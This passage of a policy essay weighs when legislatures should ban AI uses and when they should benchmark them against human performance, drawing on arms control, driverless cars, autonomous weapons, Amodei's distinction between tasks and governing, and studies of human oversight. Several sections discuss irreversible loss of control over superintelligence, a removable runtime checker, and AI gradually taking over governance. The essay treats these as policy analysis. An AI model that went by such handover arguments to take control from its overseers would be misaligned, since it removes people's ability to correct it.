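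The break-even rule also doesn't account for who gains and who loses. Suppose self-driving cars save 120 passengers but kill 20 cyclists who would have lived if people were driving. Under the rule, this is a net gain of 100 lives, but the cyclists' families could fairly complain that the company had protected its customers by putting cyclists at greater risk. Britain's draft safety principles have a separate rule against this, and a legislator who uses the break-even rule needs similar limits.

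### Whether anyone can enforce the ban

A ban that nobody can verify constrains only those who would comply voluntarily. Arms control has dealt with this problem the longest. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) points out that treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines treat some risks as intolerable instead of trying to manage them. But governments have enforced some of these treaties much more successfully than others.

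*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) compares the verification problems of military AI to those of the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which forbade countries to develop or stockpile germ weapons but created no inspectorate. The Soviet Union joined and then secretly expanded its programme, while the United States, which had given up its own germ weapons, kept to the convention. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The government blamed contaminated meat, and the military's role was not acknowledged until 1992, by the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin.

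The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans production and possession as well as use, and gives an international organisation, the OPCW, the power to inspect. In 2023 the OPCW announced that it had verified the destruction of every chemical stockpile that member countries had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes. But four countries remained outside the treaty, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction*, and many governments accuse two member countries, Russia and Syria, of keeping secret stocks and using them.

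Inspection may not be the only reason the chemical weapons ban has worked, because gas is of limited use against troops with masks and protective suits. Lena Trabucco, a military law scholar, writes in an essay for the Hoover Institution that efforts to ban a weapon usually collapse once it becomes central to military power. AI may well be reaching that point. She adds that algorithms leave few physical traces, unlike the chemical stockpiles that inspectors could count.

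A ban has better prospects of being verified where the dangerous system needs a lot of hardware. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), the strongest inspection systems for three types of nuclear treaty have had no known major failures, though earlier, weaker ones had significant failures. The paper gives reasons for cautious optimism about checking AI development that uses very large amounts of computing. Such checks would help a ban on superintelligence much more than a ban on autonomous drones.

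How strict inspection must be also depends on how much one violator can undermine the ban. Each country that stops laying landmines spares some civilians even if its neighbour carries on, so a landmine treaty is worth having despite some violations. But a single violator could make a ban on superintelligence fail completely, and a poorly enforced ban might only slow down the careful developers.

### Writing a ban that inspectors can use

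Inspectors also need a definition they can apply. In the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025), the computer scientist Stuart Russell and eight colleagues say that a red line, meaning a limit that AI must never cross, should be clear, obviously unacceptable to cross, and the same everywhere. They admit that some of their examples fall short. Advice on weapons of mass destruction is hard to define because the same answer may help an expert but not a novice. Countries also define defamation and discrimination differently.

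Earlier bans have failed because their terms were unclear or did not apply to everyone. Chesterman discusses a 1989 treaty that defined a mercenary partly by the desire for private gain, which prosecutors could hardly prove. Trabucco writes that when governments banned expanding bullets in 1899, many colonial powers argued that the ban covered only wars among European nations.

However, one researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) said that the more concrete a red line is, the less it has to do with the danger that prompted it. "Autonomous self-improvement", for example, describes the danger but gives an inspector nothing to measure. A former employee of a leading AI laboratory called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Even supporters of red lines saw problems in applying them, and some interviewees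 thought that a line drawn too early would block useful work.

Campaigners for international red lines mostly want developers to show, before releasing a model, that it lacks a dangerous ability. The laws that Schwab and colleagues examined mostly forbid certain uses instead. The campaigners' approach puts the burden of proof on the company, which knows the model best but also has a reason to test it lightly.

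Engineers can also build a ban into an AI system. Ahn proposes a separate program that checks the system's requests before it acts and blocks forbidden actions, such as sending a particular command to outside software. This prevents the harm instead of punishing it afterwards. The check suits a hospital or a bank that wants to obey the law, but an army that wanted to break a treaty could remove it.

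### An ordered set of questions

The list below draws on the six cases and the arguments above, but no author named here has proposed it. A legislator could ask these questions in order about a specific use, such as renewing prescriptions, rather than about "medical AI" as a whole.

1. **Would this use wrong someone even if the machine made no mistakes?** If so, the legislature should say what the wrong is and who suffers it, and find out whether those people agree. If they do not object, or could easily refuse, disclosure and consent may be enough. Otherwise the use is a candidate for a ban of principle.
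2. **If the system proves unsafe, how much harm could it do before somebody stops it?** If the possible loss is enormous and nobody could stop it, even a small chance of failure justifies a provisional ban. The law should then say what evidence would end the ban, since a good track record may be impossible or uninformative.
3. **Can anyone measure the harm, and compare it with a stated standard?** If so, the legislature should set a benchmark and choose the comparator before it sees the results. If not, it can allow supervised trials with a speed limit, so that the evidence can accumulate.
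4. **Who will answer for the harm?** Until the law names someone who can pay, lose a licence or go to prison, the legislature should withhold permission.
5. **Can inspectors detect a breach?** If not, the rule needs a different target, such as chips, sales or records. If there is no better target, the legislature has to ask whether a rule that only honest people follow would do more good than harm.

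Driverless taxis pass the first question unless the legislator objects to the loss of jobs itself, as some people in Minneapolis do. They pass the second because officials can withdraw them, so they reach the third and are judged against a benchmark. Emotion recognition at work fails the first question for anyone who thinks employers have no business knowing what workers feel. Superintelligence fails the second question.

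Most legislators would get as far as the third question with therapy chatbots, which suggests that Illinois should allow supervised trials. The answer to the first question is disputed for autonomous weapons that target people. Even a government that saw nothing wrong with these weapons would have trouble with the fifth question, and with the third, because armies publish no error rates.

The most serious objection to this order is that it gives the first question too much weight. Suppose a machine would let a city jail up to 40% fewer people without any increase in missed court dates, but the legislature decides that a bail decision by a machine slightly wrongs the defendant. The order then favours a ban, so people who could have gone home stay in jail to avoid a slight wrong. The legislature could instead ask how much good would outweigh the wrong, but the wrong then becomes one more loss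 to add to *L*, and the list becomes the break-even rule with a made-up number for dignity.

A legislature can take a position between these two by banning a use because it is wrong, except when the stakes are very high. The EU did roughly this with live face recognition, which police may use to find a murder suspect but not a suspected shoplifter. No calculation can determine how high the stakes must be, so two legislatures could answer all five questions honestly from the same evidence and still pass different laws.

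## Whether it is consistent to ban some uses and benchmark others

The laws of a single country can also seem to contradict each other. Many people would allow driverless cars because they kill fewer people than human drivers do, but would ban autonomous weapons even if they killed fewer civilians than soldiers do. The charge of inconsistency has four steps:

1. Governments should let a machine take over a dangerous job if it would harm fewer innocent people than humans do.
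2. Driverless cars harm fewer innocent people than human drivers do, so governments should allow them.
3. Suppose that autonomous weapons came to harm fewer civilians than soldiers do.
4. Governments should then allow autonomous weapons.

Someone who wants to allow the cars but ban the weapons can deny that step 3 will ever come true, or point to harms it leaves out, such as more frequent wars. Both replies are predictions, so they support only a provisional ban. Defending a ban on principle requires rejecting step 1 as a general rule and naming something else that matters in war but not on the road.

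### Sparrow on cars and on weapons

Robert Sparrow's views are a good test of the charge of inconsistency, because he would ban autonomous weapons and eventually human drivers too. In *When human beings are like drunk robots*, Sparrow and Howard (2017) start from the idea that people may risk their own lives but have a much weaker right to risk the lives of others who haven't agreed to it. The public accepts the danger of ordinary driving because it needs transport, but resents drunk driving because the extra danger serves no purpose. Once a car can drive itself more safely than a person can, anyone who takes the wheel also adds unnecessary danger. Sparrow and Howard conclude that companies should not sell driverless cars until the cars are safer than human drivers, and that human driving should then be illegal.

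They expect this to happen gradually. Owners keep a car for about a decade, and some love driving, so governments would probably start by requiring new cars to have no manual controls. Bhargava and Berkey (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving*, also compare human driving with drunk driving. They argue that the usual reasons for compulsory vaccination would justify a ban on making, selling and buying new conventional cars.

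The average driver is an awkward benchmark because a reckless minority causes most of the deaths. Suppose nine in ten drivers each cause 5 deaths per billion miles and the tenth causes 55. A machine that causes 8 would beat the average of 10 but be more dangerous than nine in ten drivers. Someone who wants to save the most lives would release it immediately, while someone who follows Immanuel Kant in refusing to sacrifice one person for another's benefit might wait until it was safer than most drivers, or even the best. Sparrow and Howard favour early release because they think governments should judge public health policy by its total results.

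In *Robots and Respect*, Sparrow refuses to reason about war in this way. He suggests that an army can't excuse negligently killing two civilians for every ten enemy fighters by pointing out that other armies kill three. He also rejects the argument that civilians might prefer robots to badly trained soldiers. In his view their choice is coerced, because both threats come from people who had no right to make them choose. Their preference therefore gives nobody permission to attack, but if an attack is coming anyway, banning the weapon they prefer leaves them in more danger.

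Two premises together would support both of Sparrow's conclusions:

- Nobody should impose avoidable danger on people who haven't agreed to it.
- Nobody should attack a person in a way that denies their humanity, even if it is the less dangerous way.

Nobody is attacking a pedestrian whom a car hits by accident, so only the first premise applies to driving, and it favours the safer driver. Both premises apply in war, so Sparrow is consistent as long as the second outranks the first. But that ranking means accepting harm to civilians whom a safer weapon would have spared.

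The second premise also depends on public attitudes, because Sparrow ties disrespect partly to convention. If people came to think it degrading to be killed by a driverless car, his premise would begin to count against the cars.

### Machines that can't act for the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, make two objections to autonomous weapons. The first is that nobody can write moral judgement down as a set of rules, so a machine that follows rules can't exercise it. They had in mind narrow software that couldn't hold a conversation, and the objection has less force against models that learn from examples.

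The second objection applies even to a machine that always makes the right choice. A racist might join the army in a just war because he wants to kill members of the enemy's ethnic group, yet obey the laws of war. Most people would still find it disturbing to send him, because he kills for the wrong reasons. A machine has no hatred, but it has no good reasons either. Purves and colleagues compare it to a sociopath who feels nothing about the killing.

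Neither a driverless car nor an autonomous weapon can act for good reasons, and in an emergency the car may have to swerve towards one person or another. Purves and colleagues hoped that their objection to autonomous weapons wouldn't apply to other technologies, but allowed that any sound objection to the weapons might also count against those. They can defend driverless cars in two ways. First, these cars save lives mainly by making fewer practical mistakes, such as failing to see a cyclist, and avoiding those mistakes doesn't require moral judgement. Second, Purves and colleagues treat the lack of right reasons as one consideration that others can outweigh.

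The second defence is a large concession, because if enough saved lives can outweigh the objection for cars, they can outweigh it for weapons. Purves and colleagues accept this. Their argument therefore raises the standard an autonomous weapon must meet, but it doesn't support a ban that holds regardless of the weapon's record.

The objection may still have implausible implications. An old-fashioned landmine kills whoever steps on it, but one that could tell soldiers from children would choose its victims, so the objection would apply only to the newer mine. Purves and colleagues accept this and weigh it against the lives of the children. But it is odd to count the ability to recognise a child as even a small point against a mine. The objection would also apply to a formula that ranks patients for donated organs. A defender could answer that doctors chose the formula for good reasons, but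 officers and engineers might also have good reasons for how they set up a weapon. Jenkins and Purves (2016), in *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI*, expect people to leave many more such decisions to machines, including how to share out benefits and burdens.

The objection works better if its strength depends on how much of a task consists of judging a person. Deciding whether someone deserves prison is almost entirely such judgement, while staying in a lane involves almost none. This version would allow self-driving cars without any weighing of lives. It would also cover sentencing, which the original article, about weapons, was not meant to settle.

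### If only results matter

A consequentialist, who judges actions only by their results, accepts step 1 of the charge as long as "harm" covers everything that follows. They can still support a provisional ban on autonomous weapons while armies publish no error rates. But they must also seriously consider a ban on human driving, weighing the deaths only against the pleasure of driving and the cost of the change. Some people who accuse their opponents of a double standard over weapons don't want to give up driving themselves.

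Horst Eidenmüller, a law professor at Oxford, sees a danger in reasoning only about welfare. In *How Shall We Regulate Autonomous Machines?*, published on Oxford Law Blogs, he defends separate standards for people and machines. He sees nothing wrong with requiring driverless cars to be much safer than human drivers, or with letting people drive even though they are worse at it. Western law, he argues, makes allowances for human weakness and gives people protections that it doesn't give machines. If the law held both to one standard, machines would have a cost advantage, and people might be shut out of more and more activities, even going for a walk.

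Someone could apply this principle consistently to every field, but while a government waits for cars to become much safer than human drivers, people die in crashes that somewhat safer cars would have prevented. Eidenmüller's argument also supports keeping human drivers more strongly than it supports banning AI weapons. It shows that machines may have to meet a higher benchmark, and a good enough weapon could still meet it.

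### Killing on purpose

Another reply to the charge of inconsistency relies on the old distinction between intending harm and only risking it. A car company knows that its cars will kill somebody but does not want them to, whereas an army sends a weapon in order to kill. On this view, a machine may take over an activity that carries a risk of harm, but only a person may decide to harm someone.

The distinction fits several of the six cases. A judge who jails a defendant takes away their liberty on purpose, so the distinction would bar machines from sentencing people as well as from choosing whom to kill. Driving and renewing prescriptions would be judged against human performance, since any harm there is unintended. The distinction doesn't justify banning superintelligence, because nobody intends to lose control of it, but the worry about a single irreversible failure is enough to justify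 a ban.

Germany's 2021 law on driverless cars makes a similar distinction within one technology. It allows the cars on approved routes but forbids their software to choose between people in an unavoidable crash by personal characteristics such as age or sex. A company couldn't get around this ban by showing that its software saved more years of life by sparing the young. The permission and the ban are compatible because they concern different decisions.

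The distinction between intention and risk has a weak point in war. Armies kill many civilians by mistake, or as a side effect of attacking something else, and these are the deaths that a machine is assumed to reduce in step 3. If a missile aimed at an arms depot kills the family next door, nobody intended the family's deaths, just as nobody intends a road death. The distinction may explain why a person, rather than a machine, should decide whether to kill an enemy soldier, but it doesn't explain why the family should accept more danger to keep that decision with a person. A defender could reply that someone has to judge whether destroying the depot is worth the family's lives, and that this is itself a decision about people. That is reasonable, but it depends on the idea that certain judgements belong to people, which the distinction doesn't establish.

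### Amodei's line between governing and tasks

In November 2026 the head of a leading AI company proposed a different line between uses to ban and uses to benchmark. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, an Axios report, described a view common inside Anthropic that humanity should hand some decisions to superintelligent AI. Supporters of this view said that once statistics show self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, people should drive far less or not at all. By the same reasoning, it would be irrational to keep control from a system that had proved better than people at curing diseases or preventing disasters. This argument applies step 1 of the charge to almost everything.

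Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea", according to Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'*. But he had a mixed view of letting AI complete particular tasks, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, quotes him as saying that giving AI more autonomy in such tasks is "clearly desirable in many cases" and will save many lives. He also thought governments or companies might have to slow some uses to limit job losses, and restrict AI that builds its own successors.

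In effect, Amodei wants a ban on principle for AI that governs and something closer to a benchmark for AI that does a job. He argues that gains in efficiency or security never justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". Castro (2026) reports in the Newsweek article *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Amodei drew a comparison with autocracy, which might make decisions faster but would still not be worth having.

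His critics mostly doubt that he has kept to this line. Axios collected his earlier remarks. In February he told the *New York Times* that people would want AI to take over in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". In 2024 he described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources based on what the systems think makes sense to reward in people. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that his reply did not address remarks like these, and Axios stood by its report. But he had also said that there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if people made worse decisions.

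Outside commentators disagree about his sincerity. *Being Against Handoverism* (Mowshowitz, 2026) found that the reply matched Amodei's earlier public statements. *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (Williams, 2026) still holds that it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports a handover. *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (Lovely, 2026) objects that what Amodei calls tasks already lack democratic consent, because nobody voted for a project to replace people with machines.

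The company's rivals say much the same as Amodei. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also called a gradual handover of society a "terrible idea", and Amodei complained that other companies repeat slogans about human control while building similar products. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published by OpenAI on 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further and called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

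Amodei's line between completing a task and governing is hard to apply to autonomous weapons. In February he told CBS that fully autonomous weapons might eventually be "needed for the defense of democracy" if adversaries deployed them first. He could say that a weapon under an elected government's command is completing a task, but a critic could just as well call it governing, because using force against people is the most basic power of a state. He also justifies allowing the weapons on grounds of security, which he says must never override self-determination.

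### When tasks add up to governing

The line between banned and benchmarked uses faces a bigger problem if AI takes over many tasks one at a time. Suppose a welfare ministry uses software to forecast demand, check claims, look for fraud, draft decisions, answer appeals and recommend next year's budget, and each program beat the civil servants who used to do that job. The minister still signs everything but no longer has anyone who can tell whether a recommendation is wrong. AI would then in effect run the welfare system, although nobody decided that it should.

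A benchmark can't detect this, because it tests one task at a time. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thinks the industry expects something like it. In a lecture reported in The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) and later published as *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), he said that people in AI have largely accepted a future where machines take increasing control of companies and governing bodies. He said they accept it because they think it is inevitable, not because they agree that it is good. Castro quotes comments circulated on X in which the historian Yuval Noah Harari voices a similar fear, that within 20 years nobody may understand finance, politics or science.

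Two additions would strengthen the line Amodei draws. The first is to define governing by what a decision does, so that choosing a society's aims, making rules that bind other people and ordering the use of force stay with people however well AI scores. The second is to require that people remain able to take a task back, by keeping enough trained staff and regularly working without the software to prove that they can.

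Medical evidence suggests that this ability can fade quickly. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish clinics where doctors had started to use AI to spot precancerous growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the share of patients in whom doctors found a growth fell from 28.4 percent before the software arrived to 22.4 percent afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so other changes between the two periods may explain part of the fall. Sparrow and Howard expect drivers to lose their skill in the same way. Losing a skill matters little if the machine is reliable and nobody ever needs to replace it, but a ministry that can't work without its software can't in practice reject the software's advice.

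### What the public objects to

In nine studies, the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray found that people disliked machines making moral decisions in driving, law, medicine and war (*People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, 2018). The dislike was linked to a belief that machines can neither fully think nor feel, and it persisted even when the machine's decision turned out well. They tried to reduce the dislike by limiting the machine to advice, making it seem more capable of feeling and making it seem more expert. Some of these changes helped, but none eliminated it.

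The people in these studies were therefore more consistent than the charge of inconsistency suggests, since they objected to machines on the road as well as on the battlefield. But Bigman and Gray asked about moral decisions, such as whose life to put at risk, and a car makes very few of those in a million miles. Someone could dislike machines making such decisions and still welcome a car that brakes in time.

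In *Performance or Principle* (2025), Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School surveyed 2,357 Americans, matched to the population on census characteristics, about automating 940 occupations. The public supported automating 30 percent of the occupations given AI's abilities at the time, and 58 percent when the researchers described an AI that outperformed people at lower cost. People found automating 12 percent of the occupations, including caregiving, therapy and spiritual leadership, morally repugnant however well the AI performed.

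Most of the resistance that Friis and Riley measured was provisional, and only a small core rested on principle. That core includes therapy, so the Illinois ban has more popular support than one would expect from the chatbot trials alone. But objecting to AI in an occupation doesn't necessarily mean supporting a ban, since a person may find an AI priest repugnant and still think a neighbour should be free to consult one.

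The two sets of results are consistent if people react mainly to the description of the machine's work. They tend to accept a machine that does a job well and to object when a researcher points out that the job includes a moral choice. This is a problem for basing a ban on popular feeling, as Sparrow partly does, because opinion might follow whichever description campaigners on either side popularise. Both studies also measured stated opinions about imagined machines, and both appeared before the more capable systems of 2026.

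### A person who has to approve

Politicians often try to satisfy both sides by requiring human oversight, so that a person adds judgement to the machine's accuracy. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan reviewed 41 such policies and found that people mostly can't do the supervising expected of them. He also found that the policies make it easier for a government to adopt a bad algorithm, because the presence of a person reassures the public and gives the agency and the seller someone else to blame.

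Experiments since then mostly support the first point. In 2025 Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians in Pakistan, all trained in using AI, a set of written cases and diagnostic advice from a chatbot. Half got sound advice throughout, and the other half got advice with deliberate errors in some cases. Diagnostic accuracy averaged 84.9 percent in the first group and 73.3 percent in the second. The physicians were free to ignore the chatbot, but they often didn't notice it was wrong.

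Human reviewers also miss bias. In 2025, Kyra Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington had 528 people choose between job applicants, with or without advice from a simulated AI. People who had no AI, or an unbiased one, chose applicants of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one race, people followed its preference in up to 90 percent of cases, so an employer who relied on them to catch discrimination would have caught very little of it.

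Reviewers sometimes do help. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments in 2024 and found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to gain where people were better than the AI and to lose where the AI was better. The reason is easy to see with a little algebra. Let *e* be the share of cases the machine gets wrong, *c* the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of correct decisions that the reviewer wrongly overturns. Review reduces the number of errors only if

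*c* × *e* > *f* × (1 − *e*).

If the machine errs in 2 percent of cases and the reviewer corrects half of those errors, review reduces the total number of errors only if the reviewer wrongly overturns fewer than about one in 100 correct decisions. If the machine improves to one error in 1,000 cases and the reviewer still corrects half, the limit falls to about one in 2,000, which few people could achieve. This calculation counts all errors equally, so review can still be worthwhile if it catches the few errors that would cause deaths. But as machines improve, requiring human approval tends to add more errors than it corrects.

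Whether a human check makes sense also depends on how much time the person has. Sparrow and Howard report that a person who has stopped paying attention to the road needs at least two seconds, and sometimes more than 30, to understand what is happening. A safety monitor in a self-driving taxi therefore can't do much in an emergency that lasts one second. A physician renewing a prescription can take as long as the clinic allows, so a human check makes far more sense there.

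A legislature that still wants a person to approve should say why. If the reason is accuracy, the law should require a test of the reviewer and the machine together, and drop the approval requirement if the machine does better alone. If the reason is that citizens are owed a decision from somebody accountable, accuracy is irrelevant, but the reviewer needs enough time, information and freedom to decide differently. Green would put more of the burden on the agency, which would have to show that the algorithm suits the decision and produce evidence that the proposed supervision works. The public would then review the plan before the agency could use the algorithm.

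### Which mixed positions hold together

A consistent position can still be wrong. For example, it is consistent to want to ban every machine, or none. The table sorts more common positions by whether their reasons are consistent with each other.

| Position | Verdict | What it commits its holder to |
|---|---|---|
| Allow any machine that causes less total harm than people do | Consistent | Accepting autonomous weapons if they pass, and considering a ban on human driving |
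| Allow driverless cars, but ban weapons that target people because a person must decide to kill | Consistent | Keeping the ban even if it costs civilian lives |
| Allow driverless cars, but ban superintelligence because its first failure could be irreversible | Consistent, and better with exit terms | Saying what proof of control would be enough |
| Let software issue parking fines, but keep human judges where the law is vague | Consistent | Keeping human judges there even if software is more uniform |
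| Ban AI therapists because their advice is unsafe | Needs an exit condition | Naming the trial result that would end the ban |
| Require a doctor's approval until the AI has a good record | Needs an exit condition | Setting the level of agreement and the number of cases |
| Let AI do any task it does better, but never let it govern | Needs a stopping point | Limiting the total and keeping people able to take tasks back |
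| Allow driverless cars, but hold that no machine may ever make a life-or-death decision | Inconsistent | Giving up one or the other, since cars make such decisions in emergencies |
| Ban autonomous weapons only to save civilians, and keep the ban if it costs more civilian lives overall | Inconsistent | Finding another reason or lifting the ban |
| Require human approval for accuracy where reviewers add errors | Inconsistent | Dropping the requirement or defending it as a matter of accountability |

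Two of the inconsistent positions are easy to fix. Someone who says that no machine may ever make a life-or-death decision probably means that no machine may decide to kill a person on purpose, which would still allow driverless cars. Someone who demands human approval can defend it on grounds of accountability and accept a few more errors. The position on weapons is harder to fix, because its holder would have to tell civilians that protecting them is no longer the reason for the ban.
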